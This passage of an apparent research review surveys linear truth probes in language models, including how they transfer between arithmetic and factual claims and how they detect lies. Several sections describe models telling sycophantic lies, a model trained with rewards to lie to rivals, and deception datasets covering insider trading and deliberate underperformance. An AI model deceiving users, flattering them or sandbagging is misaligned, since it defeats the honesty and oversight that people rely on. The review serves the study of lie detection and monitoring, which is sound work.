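The remaining tests used probes trained on plain and negated statements from all six topics, mostly in Llama-3.1-8B. These probes beat chance on conjunctions and disjunctions for every topic, though disjunctions were harder for animals, chemical symbols and Spanish words. They also transferred to question answering. One test used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, with one right and one wrong answer per question. The probes generally ranked these answers better than probes trained on MMLU. Adding solved examples to the prompt usually helped, and having wrong answers in three of the five examples made almost no difference.

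Bao and colleagues then used a probe to filter the model's own trivia answers, 55.3 per cent of which were right. The probe accepted 80.3 per cent of the sampled answers, and 64.1 per cent of those it accepted were right. It therefore accepted about 93 per cent of the right answers and 65 per cent of the wrong ones, so it is a weak filter at that cutoff.

The probes also worked when the prompt supplied the relevant passage, as in reading-comprehension questions and news summaries. A truth direction might therefore also cover whether a claim follows from a text, which is closer to a formal question. The science questions don't test this separately from factual truth, because their right answers are also true in the world.

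If weak models are the main cause, transfer from formal to factual claims should improve as models become more capable. Bao and colleagues' data can't confirm this, because they tested logical form with statement sets that contain no arithmetic, and MMLU's mathematics questions count only towards a single overall score.

### Unfamiliar wording

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* tests whether models separate true from false only when statements resemble their training text. The researchers measured how unfamiliar a statement is by its perplexity, which is high when a model finds the text improbable. For a statement of $N$ tokens $u_1, \dots, u_N$, it is

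$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i \mid u_1, \dots, u_{i-1})\right)$$

A model that gives every token a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10. The researchers checked the measure using OLMo, a family of models with public training data, and found that perplexity closely tracked how often a statement's word sequences occur in that data.

The researchers altered statements by adding typos or punctuation, inserting "not", reordering the words in the style of Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translating them into French and Spanish. They then trained new probes on each altered version. The results therefore show whether true and false statements remain separable, but don't directly measure whether a probe trained on one version works on another.

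In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, probes on the original simple statements had an AUROC of at least 0.96. AUROC fell as perplexity rose, and the same happened on three question-answering datasets and in most of the ten models. Among the models compared, the standardised slope of this decline was steepest in Llama 3.1 70B (−1.53) and almost flat in Gemma-3 4B (−0.07). The exact values may be unreliable, because the paper gives both −1.76 and −0.53 for what appears to be the same model, probe and dataset.

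In Bao and colleagues' tests, the 70B models handled negation best. This is compatible with the other 70B result, because a model could handle "not" well and still fail to track the truth of a statement full of typos. Together, the two findings show that a more capable model does not necessarily have a more robust truth signal in every respect.

Resemblance to training text can't be the whole cause even in this study. Translation did not measurably raise perplexity, yet it hurt the probes more than changes that did. Probe performance fell little on some subjects with unfamiliar wording, such as electrical engineering, but sharply on the more familiar US history questions. The probes were no more robust on statements that the model answered correctly in the original benchmark than on the full set. Some of the decline may also reflect lost content, since a typo in a city's name can make it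 unclear which city is meant.

For Llama 3.1 8B, new probes trained on negated statements did as well as probes trained on the original statements. This can be consistent with the transfer failures that Bao and colleagues found on two topics in the same model. A model can separate true from false within plain statements and within negated statements while using partly different directions for each, as the two-direction account in *Truth is Universal* predicts.

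Unfamiliar wording doesn't rule out transfer. Marks and Tegmark's sentences comparing spelled-out numbers are unusual, yet probes trained on them transferred well to claims about Spanish translations. If familiarity matters most, training probes on formal claims should be difficult, because a sentence like "531 times 955 is 507,105" probably appears in hardly any training text, so its truth should be hard to detect.

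### Claims about things the model has never met

A claim can also be unfamiliar because the model has learned nothing about its subject. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) wrote true and false statements about city locations, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. They added a third group of statements whose truth no model can have learned, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which names two invented places. The dataset for each topic has between 6,900 and 8,500 statements, about half of them negated.

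One study tested 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. It used conformal prediction to let probes trained on true and false statements abstain, and counted an abstention as "neither". The probes still often labelled invented statements confidently as true or false. They also transferred poorly between the study's three datasets, all of which are factual.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built a probe that considers every token of a sentence. They first fitted a linear classifier to find the few most informative tokens in each sentence. They then kept the highest-scoring tokens only if they occurred where the statement becomes true or false, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia", and fitted a second classifier to them. They combined three such probes, for true, false and neither, into one that gives a probability for each label. The combined probe did better than the two-way probes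 both within and across datasets.

They also report that the directions for "true" and "false" are not opposites, and conclude that models do not encode truth and falsehood symmetrically. That doesn't follow, because each direction separates one group from the other two combined. Suppose true statements average (1, 0), false ones (−1, 0) and invented ones (0, 3), so that truth and falsehood are opposites. With groups of equal size, the difference of means is (1.5, −1.5) for "true" against the rest and (−1.5, −1.5) for "false" against the rest. These directions are perpendicular only because each also separates its group from the invented statements.

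The better-supported finding is that models have a further signal that distinguishes invented statements from true and false ones. This signal might reflect missing knowledge or only strange words. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say their invented statements need to be checked against real facts that the models don't know.

Training data made up of formal claims would contain no examples of missing knowledge, because such claims almost always have a definite answer. Even a sum with unfamiliar numbers is right or wrong. A probe trained on this data could therefore give confident scores to factual claims about which the model has learned nothing.

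### Training text from reliable and unreliable writers

Language models learn from text that mixes unlabelled truths and falsehoods. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that a model learns to recognise what kind of writer produced a text, because this helps it predict what comes next. If reliable writers have features in common, the model can group them into a "truthful persona", and a truth probe may be detecting that persona.

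To test this, the researchers built a toy world of invented operators. Each operator takes two numbers and has two possible meanings. The researchers chose one meaning at random and called it true. For example, "3 op 2" might equal 5 under the true meaning (addition) and 1 under the false one (subtraction). Each line of training text names a writer and gives an equation, such as "A | 3 op 2 = 5".

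In one version of this world, writers A and B use the true meaning of every operator at least 80 per cent of the time, while C and D use it at most 20 per cent of the time. In the other version, each writer is reliable on a different set of operators, so no writer is reliable on all of them. Joshi and colleagues trained a four-layer model from scratch on each version. They then trained a linear probe on half of the operators to predict, from the activation at the equals sign, whether the model's answer would be true, and tested it on the other half.

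The probe worked better on the unseen operators when the training text included generally reliable writers. Without them, its results varied widely between runs. A second experiment added new writers whose text covered only three of the four operators. When reliable writers formed a group, the model gave true answers on the fourth operator for a new writer who had been reliable on the other three. Otherwise, it gave false answers for that writer, apparently because the most similar writer in the training text used the false meaning of the fourth operator.

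Calculation doesn't settle the claims in this world, although they look formal. "3 op 2 = 1" is false only because the researchers defined "op" as addition, so the model has to rely on who is writing. The model also seems to work out both answers before choosing. Separate linear probes recovered the true answer with 92 to 100 per cent accuracy and the false one with 79 to 96 per cent, whichever writer the line named. Control probes for the answer to an unrelated operation reached at most 48 per cent.

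Joshi and colleagues also further trained Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA, on true answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. On unrelated questions of the same kind, the share of truthful answers rose from 39 to 74 per cent according to an automatic judge, and from 32 to 58 per cent according to human raters. Training on ordinary trivia produced no such gain. This suggests that truthfulness is a general trait that a small amount of training can strengthen, although all the questions were factual.

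### Truth as a way to predict the next claim

Ravfogel and colleagues removed the named writers and kept only the assumption that true statements tend to appear together. Each training example in their toy setting has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute, as in "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability $\rho$ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that detects whether the first attribute is correct can use that to set its confidence in the final token.

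With many possible attributes, noticing this lowers the average prediction loss by

$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits. The gain is 1 bit if half of the examples are true, and only 0.08 bits if 99 per cent are. But even that small gain was enough for the model to learn a linear truth signal.

The simplest version of their model works in three steps:

1. It memorises the attribute of each subject, so "France" retrieves "Paris".
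2. It combines what the subject retrieves with the attribute in the text. The two contributions have opposite signs, so they largely cancel if the attribute is correct and leave a remainder if it is wrong.
3. It rescales the resulting vector to a fixed length, a standard operation called layer normalisation. With no remainder, the parts that are the same in every example take up more of that length.

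For example, suppose the part common to all examples has length 1, and a wrong attribute leaves a remainder of length 2 at right angles to it. Before rescaling, the common part is 1 for both true and false examples. Afterwards, it is still 1 for true examples but $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$ for false ones, so a linear probe can separate them. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, in their model, no linear probe can separate them without this rescaling.

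In a trainable version with 512 subjects and $\rho = 0.99$, memorisation took about 1,000 batches, and the truth signal appeared abruptly at around 7,500 batches. A model could therefore memorise many facts long before it develops a direction that separates true from false.

The assumption about training text has some support. Of the events that annotators judged with certainty in 2,913 news articles, they marked 2.1 per cent as not having happened. Two such events occurred in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance. Llama-3-8B also behaved as the assumption implies, giving the correct final word of a third sentence a probability 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones.

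### If sums and facts come from different sources

Ravfogel and colleagues' calculation can be extended to formal and factual claims that come from different kinds of text. Suppose each document contains one sum and one factual claim, each true half the time, and they are both true or both false in a share $a$ of documents. Knowing whether the sum is true lowers the prediction loss on the factual claim by $1 - H_2(a)$ bits. The gain is 1 bit if they always agree, 0.19 bits if they agree three-quarters of the time, and zero if they agree half the time, as they would by chance.

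If errors in sums come mostly from student exercises and errors in facts mostly from gossip sites, and the two kinds of error do not tend to appear together, training does not push the model to use one signal for both. Joshi and colleagues' toy world leads to a similar prediction, because writers who are reliable about sums but not facts would resemble its version without a persona, where probes transferred erratically. A probe trained on sums might then work on facts in one model and fail in another with no obvious difference between the two models.

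A shared signal could still arise from the way the model is built. In Ravfogel and colleagues' mechanism, the model compares the attribute it predicts with the one in its input. If it makes this comparison the same way for calculated and recalled answers, both could produce the same truth direction, even if errors in the two kinds of answer never occur together.

Neither paper tests this. In their natural-language experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues trained each small model on one kind of fact at a time and left transfer between kinds to future work. In their introduction, they write that "2 + 2 = 4" and a false claim about France's capital fall on opposite sides of a single boundary, but their experiments contain no sums.

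### Calculating and recalling

The remaining explanation is that a model checks arithmetic and recalls facts in different ways. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, traced how Llama3-8B completes prompts such as "226 − 68 =", with operands and results from 0 to 1,000. They replaced one component's output at a time with its output on a different arithmetic prompt and measured how much the model's answer changed.

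A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the equals sign. Neurons in the middle and late layers then build up the answer there. These components account for 96 per cent of the model's performance on sums it gets right. A linear classifier could recover the answer accurately only at the equals sign, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

Each neuron follows a simple rule, such as raising the score of results between 150 and 180 in a subtraction. Many such rules together pick out the right number, without the column method that children learn at school. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for accurate answers, and the researchers matched 91 per cent of the most important ones to recognisable types of rule. Roughly 45 per cent of the important neurons for each operation were unique to that operation, so truth directions could differ even between addition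 and multiplication.

In a statement such as "226 − 68 = 158", the model's own answer forms at the equals sign around layer 16. That answer can reach the final full stop only in later layers, so a probe on the full stop at layer 12 would be too early to use it. The probe might still work if the model has a cruder check, such as whether the last digit fits. Poulis and colleagues later found that the truth of arithmetic claims does become detectable in later layers than the truth of factual claims.

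Models may handle small sums in a way closer to recall than to calculation, which could help explain why trivia-trained probes rank them well. Nikankin and colleagues describe the arithmetic neurons as key-value memories, in which a neuron responds to a pattern and promotes the outputs associated with it. Researchers describe factual recall the same way, and Ravfogel and colleagues build on that description. Models could handle multi-step problems, or products of twenty-digit numbers, very differently, and these experiments don't cover them.

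A model could also use the same truth signal for answers it computes differently. For example, it could recall one answer and calculate another, then represent whether each matches the text along the same direction. The isolated biology questions suggest that similar computations don't always share a signal.

### Experiments that would tell the explanations apart

The four explanations can all be partly right, but they predict different effects on transfer from formal to factual claims when a researcher changes one factor.

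| Change | Weak models | Unfamiliar wording | Training text | Different computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use a more capable model | better transfer | little change | depends on its training text | little change unless its methods change |
| Reword the sums without changing the calculation | little change | large change | little change | little change |
| Train on text where errors in sums and facts occur together | little change | little change | better transfer | little change |
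| Replace sums that need calculation with memorised ones | little change in capable models | better if the sums are also more familiar | little change | better transfer |
| Move the probe to later layers | little change | little change | little change | better transfer for calculated sums |

Existing results cover only some of these experiments. Bao and colleagues and Marks and Tegmark found that transfer tends to improve with capability, but more capable models have usually also been trained on more and better text, so this comparison can't separate the effect of capability from that of training text. Capability alone also can't explain the results on word problems, where the best trivia direction that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found was at chance even in a 70B model.

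The effect of rewording on a probe is easy to test. A researcher could write the same sums in digits, in words and as short stories, then train a probe on one version and test it on the others and on factual claims. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* comes close to this test, but it retrained its probes after every change and used no dataset of sums.

Comparing memorised sums with calculated ones can keep the form of the sentence fixed while changing how a model gets the answer. A model has probably seen "two plus two is four" many times, but may have to calculate "seventeen plus twenty-six is forty-three". If only probes trained on memorised sums transferred to facts, that would support the explanation that uneven transfer comes from differences in computation, provided that the researcher matched the two sets of sentences for perplexity.

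The training-text explanation is the hardest to test in large models, because researchers rarely know what text those models were trained on. OLMo's public training data would let them measure how often errors in sums and facts occur in the same documents. They could also train small models on two versions of the same text, one in which true sums appear alongside true facts and one in which the truth of the sums is unrelated to the truth of the facts. If a probe trained on sums transferred to facts only in models trained on the first version, its success in other models would depend partly on their training documents.

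## February 2026: general and domain-specific truth directions found together

By the start of 2026, some researchers had trained truth probes that transferred widely, while others had seen probes fail on new tasks. Both groups drew conclusions about how many truth signals a model has. Ying and colleagues argue that neither conclusion follows, because a probe can fail to find a general direction that exists, and a direction that transfers well can coexist with others that work for only one kind of claim. They propose the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis, that a model has truth directions of every degree of generality.

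### Five types of truth

Their main dataset covers definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truth. For every type except ethical, they had Google's Gemini 3 Pro write 300 to 600 true claims and then turn them into false ones by adding "not", changing a quantity or substituting wrong information. The researchers then deleted poor or ambiguous claims by hand, leaving about 600 true and 600 false claims per type. For ethical truth, they took 4,000 short descriptions of actions from an existing collection and added a reply saying that the action is, or is not, wrong.

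| Type | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides and three angles. | A triangle has four sides and four angles. |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes. | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes. |
| Logical | If a = b and b = c, then a equals c. | If a = b and b = c, then a never equals c. |
| Logical | 99 < 100. | 99 < 90. |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly. | Peter Pan cannot fly. |
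| Ethical | "This is not wrong", about telling a jury the correct information | "This is wrong", about the same action |

The logical claims are formal, but most of the published examples are rules of inference written in English. One compares two numbers, and none involves code or a calculation with several steps. A model may have learned that equality is transitive the same way it learned what a triangle is, through repetition in its training text. So transfer from these claims to facts doesn't show that a probe trained on calculated answers would work on facts.

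The researchers presented each claim as the model's reply to a user who had asked for a fact, and averaged the activations over the reply's tokens. Their main probes are logistic regressions at layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They chose the layer, probe type and averaging that gave the best transfer between types of truth, so their scores for this transfer are probably slightly too high.

### Transfer among the five types

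Probes trained and tested on the same type of claim had AUROCs above 0.95. A probe trained on any one of the five types also separated true from false claims well in the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitional claims had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical claims. Probes transferred in both directions between logical claims and the other types, so a probe trained on rules of inference could separate true factual claims from false ones.

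Shared wording could explain some of this. The same model wrote four of the five types and used the same method to make claims false, and "not" is probably much more common in the false claims than in the true ones. Suppose a third of the false claims contain "not" and no true claim does. A probe that detected only that word would have an AUROC of 1/3 + (2/3 × 0.5), or about 0.67, on all four types. That is far below 0.99, so "not" alone would not account for the result. This explanation fits the ethical claims less well, because true ones can also contain "not", as in "This is not wrong" said of an innocent action. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that model-written claims may contain other spurious features.

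### Sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying

They built two further datasets to test whether the probes detect lies. For the sycophancy dataset, they first recorded the model's answers to multiple-choice questions in science, mathematics and medicine. They then asked the same questions again, adding a short biography of an expert who names an answer. The model tells a sycophantic lie when it drops its first answer and adopts the expert's. In the honest case, the expert names the answer that the model had already given. The model agrees with the expert in both cases, so a probe cannot tell them apart by detecting agreement. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct told sycophantic lies on only 8.5 per cent of questions.

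The expectation-inverted dataset places true and false statements from Azaria and Mitchell after a request to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects false statements, so a false statement is labeled honest and a true one is labeled a lie.

Probes trained on the five truth types did little better than chance on both datasets, with AUROCs of about 0.55. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted data had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five types, so it tended to rank false claims above true ones.

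The reversed labels make the second failure hard to interpret. On the inverted data, a probe that tracked only whether the statement was true would have an AUROC of 0, and one that tracked only whether the reply was what the user asked for would have an AUROC of 1. Ordinary true claims are also what the user asked for, so a probe trained on them may learn a mixture of the two properties. Suppose the first number of an activation represents truth and the second represents whether the reply is as requested.

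| Reply | Activation | Label | Score after training on ordinary claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary request, true claim | (1, 1) | honest | 4 |
| ordinary request, false claim | (−1, −1) | lie | −4 |
| dishonest persona, true claim | (1, −1) | lie | 0 |
| dishonest persona, false claim | (−1, 1) | honest | 0 |

The difference-of-means direction for ordinary claims is (2, 2), which gives both groups of inverted replies the same score. The AUROC would therefore be 0.5, close to that of the real probes, even though this invented model does represent truth.

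Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studies the same ambiguity in a simple game and calls it perfect aliasing. The prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On the ally trials, the true value and the answer the game calls for are identical, so no training method can produce a probe that separates the two from those trials alone.

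Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied on every rival trial in the test. A truth probe trained on ally trials then had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials at the final layer, so it tracked the expected answer almost perfectly. Probes trained on both kinds of trial had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations. These probes had about twice as many training examples, including labelled lies, so separating the two labels isn't the only reason for the improvement. The prompt also contains the secret value, so the probe may be reading a stored copy of it. Still, the experiment shows that a truth probe can score far below chance while the truth remains easy to recover from the activations.

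Retraining a probe for each condition can also fail. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B fifteen instructions to deceive rivals. For one of them, a newly trained probe had an AUROC of 0.080 on rival trials, while a probe reused from a reference instruction had 0.986. Both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, so testing on honest replies could not have shown which one would fail on rival trials.

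Sycophantic lying differs in that its labels are not reversed. For these lies, Ying and colleagues compared chat models with their base versions, which have not been trained as assistants. Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional claims had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of both Llama 70B and Llama 8B. In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.62 for Llama 70B and 0.59 for Llama 8B.

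They suggest that assistant training separates sycophantic lying from other falsehoods, which might help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. They did not test whether changing the activations changes how sycophantic a model is. In the Qwen models, the separation appeared only with a stronger penalty on large probe weights, so part of the effect may depend on how they fitted the probes.

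### A cosine that takes variation into account

Ying and colleagues then asked why probes transfer between some pairs of datasets and not others. Ordinary cosine similarity did little to explain this, because it was near zero for most pairs of probes, including the definitional and empirical probes, despite their AUROC of 0.99. An activation in Llama 70B has 8,192 numbers, but the researchers estimate that activations vary along fewer than 200 dimensions.

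Mahalanobis cosine similarity takes this into account by weighting each dimension by how much the test activations vary along it:

$$\cos_{\Sigma}(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Here $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the two probes' directions, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. Suppose $w_A = (1, 1)$ and $w_B = (1, -1)$, and that the two numbers vary independently with variances of 100 and 1. The ordinary cosine is 0, because 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. The Mahalanobis version is

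$$\frac{100 - 1}{\sqrt{101}\,\sqrt{101}} = \frac{99}{101} \approx 0.98$$

The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test activations. In this example, the standard deviation of the first number is ten times that of the second. The first number largely determines both scores, so the two probes rank claims in almost the same order, even though their directions are perpendicular.

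Across all pairs of datasets, Mahalanobis cosine similarity predicted transfer AUROC almost linearly, with an R² of 0.98 (1 is an exact linear fit), compared with 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity. This undermines Azizian and colleagues' interpretation of their near-orthogonal probes, which was that truth directions with small cosines must be unrelated. It doesn't explain away the transfer failures they measured. A probe with poor AUROC on a new task has scores that correlate weakly with those of that task's own probe, so its Mahalanobis cosine would be low too.

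Three of the four researchers later worked out why the relationship is so close. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, start from a probe's signal-to-noise ratio $s$ on the test claims. This is the gap between the average scores of true and false claims, divided by the standard deviation of scores within each group. If half of the claims are true and the scores in each group follow a normal distribution, then

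$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \cos_{\Sigma} \approx \frac{s}{\sqrt{4 + s^2}}$$

The second formula compares the probe with the best linear probe for the test claims. It holds when that best probe separates the true claims from the false ones very well.

| $s$ | Mahalanobis cosine | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| −0.82 | −0.38 | 0.28 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
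| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Both columns depend only on $s$ and flatten out similarly at the extremes, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. The first row corresponds to the expectation-inverted probe's AUROC of about 0.28 on the five truth types.

The proof also weakens the original claim that geometry explains transfer. The Mahalanobis cosine and AUROC both measure how well a probe separates the test claims, so their agreement does little to explain why a probe transfers. Researchers can't use the cosine to predict transfer without labels either, because calculating it requires a probe trained on labelled test data. With those labels, they could measure the AUROC directly.

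In the follow-up, Ying and colleagues found that Mahalanobis cosine similarity had an R² above 0.93 in three models, at several layers, and for tasks unrelated to truth, such as classifying an author's gender. The R² for ordinary cosine similarity was as low as 0.06. With difference-of-means probes, the R² for the Mahalanobis version dropped to 0.79. Much of the earlier evidence on truth directions comes from these probes, so the near-perfect relationship doesn't carry over to directions found this way.

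### One probe for ten datasets

A single direction may work on two datasets even if probes trained on one transfer poorly to the other. Ying and colleagues therefore trained one probe on all ten of their datasets together. These were the five truth types, the two lying datasets, and three existing tests in which a model deceives someone while playing a role, trading on inside information or deliberately underperforming. The joint probe did about as well on each dataset as the best probe trained on a single dataset. They take this as proof that domain-general truth directions exist.

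However, a joint probe can succeed without any shared truth signal. In the earlier seven-task example, adding up separate task features was enough for an AUROC of 0.95.

If the datasets had only separate features, though, a probe trained on one would perform at chance on all the others. Probes for the five truth types transfer well to one another, which is better evidence that those types share a signal than the joint probe's success is. Pairwise transfer nearly fails for the two lying datasets, so the joint probe's success on them could come entirely from adding up separate signals. The researchers did not test this by holding a dataset out of the joint training.

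A general direction found by joint training also isn't necessarily a general direction for statement truth, because the probe's target in the expectation-inverted dataset is honesty towards the user. In the earlier example with two features, the difference between honest and dishonest replies is (2, 2) for ordinary requests and (−2, 2) for the dishonest persona. These sum to (0, 4), so with equal amounts of both kinds of data the joint direction ignores truth and detects only whether the reply is what the user asked for. The effect may be weaker in practice, since a real joint probe has many more features to use and the expectation-inverted dataset has only about 600 examples.

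Ying and colleagues recommend training lie detectors on the most diverse data available, but warn that the detectors might still miss a new kind of deception. Later studies of deception probes also find that training data matters. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) finds that probes trained on narrow data appear to rely on style, such as hedging or shorter replies, and that probes trained on more varied data learn something beyond style. Removing the part of the scores that reflects the model's uncertainty barely changed the AUROC, so these probes were not simply detecting uncertainty.

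*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) recorded a model's activations while it played different characters, found the few directions along which those activations varied most, and trained probes using only these directions. These probes transferred better across deception and sycophancy datasets than probes trained on the full activations. This fits the idea that a single dataset contains a useful shared direction that ordinary probe training fails to isolate.

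Prompt format can also affect how well probes work. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier linear probes on replies by personas who assert falsehoods. It reports that a probe trained on bare statements, like Marks and Tegmark's, can struggle when the statements appear in a chat.

### Removing general directions, then specific ones

To find directions at both ends of the spectrum, Ying and colleagues adapted a method called iterative nullspace projection. It repeatedly finds a direction that separates true from false and then deletes it from the activations. Their version has two stages:

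1. Train a probe on all the datasets together and scale its direction $v$ to length 1.
2. Remove the part of every activation that lies along $v$, using $x' = x - (v \cdot x)\,v$.
3. Train a new probe on the altered activations and repeat, which gives a series of perpendicular general directions.
4. When the shared directions are gone, run the same procedure on each dataset separately to find its specific directions.

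For example, if $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $x = (5, 5)$, then $v \cdot x = 7$ and $x' = (0.8, -0.6)$. The altered activation scores 0 along $v$, so the next probe has to use a different direction.

The researchers extracted five general directions from all the datasets. The first had accuracies from 0.85 on logical claims to 1.00 on insider trading, and the next four also did well across datasets. They then removed directions shared by only some datasets, such as definitional, empirical and fictional claims. The paper gives inconsistent counts, between 4 and 22, for the total number of shared directions removed. Finally, they found four directions for each dataset that were accurate on that dataset but close to chance on most others.

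Logical claims had the lowest accuracy along the first general direction. This may only reflect where the cutoff falls, or logical truth may align less well with the direction than other types of truth do.

The number of general directions found depends partly on the choice of probe, so finding five doesn't mean that the model has five general truth signals. Let $\delta_i$ be the average activation of true claims minus that of false claims in dataset $i$. If a direction $w$ is perpendicular to the sum of all the $\delta_i$, then the $w \cdot \delta_i$ add up to zero, so they can't all be positive. Removing the direction of that sum from the activations would therefore leave no direction along which true claims score higher on average in every dataset. A logistic regression probe usually points in a different direction, so removing its direction leaves part of the difference, which the next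 probe can use.

A direction that separates true from false claims in only one dataset might represent a particular kind of truth, but it might equally represent a surface feature of how Gemini wrote false claims of that type. Transfer scores can't distinguish the two, because both explanations predict success on one dataset and chance performance on the others.

### Erasing one type of truth at a time

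Repeated projection finds directions that are either general or specific to one type of truth. To look for directions shared by some types but not others, Ying and colleagues used least-squares concept erasure (LEACE). LEACE makes the smallest change to the activations that gives true and false claims the same average, so no linear probe can do better than chance on the erased type. The researchers erased one of the five truth types, trained new probes on every dataset using the altered activations, and repeated the transfer tests.

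As an invented example, suppose the difference between true and false is (1, 1, 0) for definitional claims, (1, 0, 1) for empirical claims and (1, 0, 0) for logical claims, with equal noise in every direction. Definitional and empirical claims share only the first coordinate, which logical claims also use. Erasing the logical truth direction removes that coordinate, leaving (0, 1, 0) for definitional claims and (0, 0, 1) for empirical claims. A probe can still separate true from false within each type, but a probe trained on one type no longer works on the other. Transfer would survive if definitional and empirical claims also shared a feature that logical claims lacked.

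In the real model, after the researchers erased one type, probes trained on the other types still performed near-perfectly in-domain. However, they now transferred to some datasets and failed completely on others, depending on which type was erased. This is the paper's strongest evidence against a single truth direction, because if the types shared just one direction, erasing any type would remove it and end transfer between all the others.

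They also fitted a mathematical model to these results. It divides the activation space into parts, each belonging to a particular group of datasets. It assumes that a probe trained on dataset A works on dataset B only through parts that belong to both, and that erasing a third dataset removes every part that belongs to that dataset. The best fit gave the most weight to parts shared by three to six datasets, and little to the part shared by all datasets or to parts specific to one.

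The fit shows that partial sharing can account for the results, but Ying and colleagues go too far in writing that it mathematically validates their hypothesis. Ten datasets can form 1,023 different groups, so many combinations of groups could fit about equally well. The fitting procedure also penalises total size, which favours sharing because a part shared by several datasets can explain transfer between many pairs at once. The selective failures after erasure remain better evidence that partial sharing occurs.

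### Steering with general and specific directions

The remaining question is whether the model uses any of these directions when it answers. Ying and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a smaller model than the one in most of their other experiments. They took 1,024 factual questions with verified answers and paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. For each question they measured

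$$\text{diff} = \log P(\text{correct answer}) - \log P(\text{wrong answer})$$

before and after adding a scaled truth direction to the output of part of layer 15. On average, the domain-specific directions increased this difference by 0.05 and the general direction reduced it by 0.07. In other words, the odds of the correct answer relative to the wrong one rose by about 5 per cent with the specific directions and fell by about 7 per cent with the general one.

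Steering had the largest effects on the tenth of questions where the model already most favoured the correct answer, with changes of about +0.10 for the specific directions and −0.11 for the general one. It did almost nothing where the model initially favoured the wrong answer. The specific directions worked mainly by making the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, but raised the wrong one more.

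The researchers conclude that general directions may be enough for monitoring a model, but that changing its behaviour requires specific ones. They acknowledge that the test favours the specific directions. Many of these came from collections of facts, and the test consisted of factual questions. The general direction also came partly from sycophancy data, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. The effects are small, and the researchers describe no comparison with random directions of the same size, so it is hard to tell how much of a 0.05 change is related to truth.

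The task may also be the wrong one for a truth direction, because retrieving the name that answers a question is different from judging whether a finished statement is true. Marks and Tegmark asked for that judgement, and directions trained on number comparisons made their 70B model reject true translations almost completely. A general direction could therefore influence judgements of truth without helping the model recall facts.

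Ying and colleagues offer another explanation, that the probe may have formed the general direction by adding together specific directions, with only the specific ones affecting the model's output. The general direction could still be useful for monitoring if the training data covered every kind of claim that matters. However, there would be no reason to expect it to work on a kind of claim missing from the training data, because the sum would not include that claim's own direction. One way to test the two explanations would be to fit the general direction without any factual data, then use it to steer the model's judgements of factual statements.

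## April 2026: probes trained on arithmetic and tested on facts

Ying and colleagues' probes transferred between logical and factual claims, but a model could have memorised most of their logical claims, which were rules of inference. Poulis and colleagues instead trained probes on arithmetic equations with one, two or three operations and tested them on statements about cities, using the same models and the same kind of probe throughout. This is the most direct test yet of whether a probe trained on arithmetic with machine-made labels works on facts.

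### Nine tasks, from one fact to three operations

They built nine sets of statements, each half true and half false. Six sets concern the locations of cities and three are arithmetic.

| Task | Example of a true statement (some shortened) | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fact | The city of Paris is in France. | 1,594 |
| Negation | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | 1,594 |
| Conjunction | Both Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. | 1,594 |
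| Counting, two cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. | 2,000 |
| Counting, five cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. | 2,000 |
| Double counting, six cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany and 1 in Greece: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Berlin, Boston. | 2,000 |
| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52. | 1,000 |
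| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48. | 1,000 |
| Three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13. | 1,000 |

The first three tasks require only recall, sometimes with a "not" or an "and". All six city tasks use the same knowledge of where cities are, so if a probe works on plain facts but fails on counting, the failure is not due to missing knowledge of the cities.

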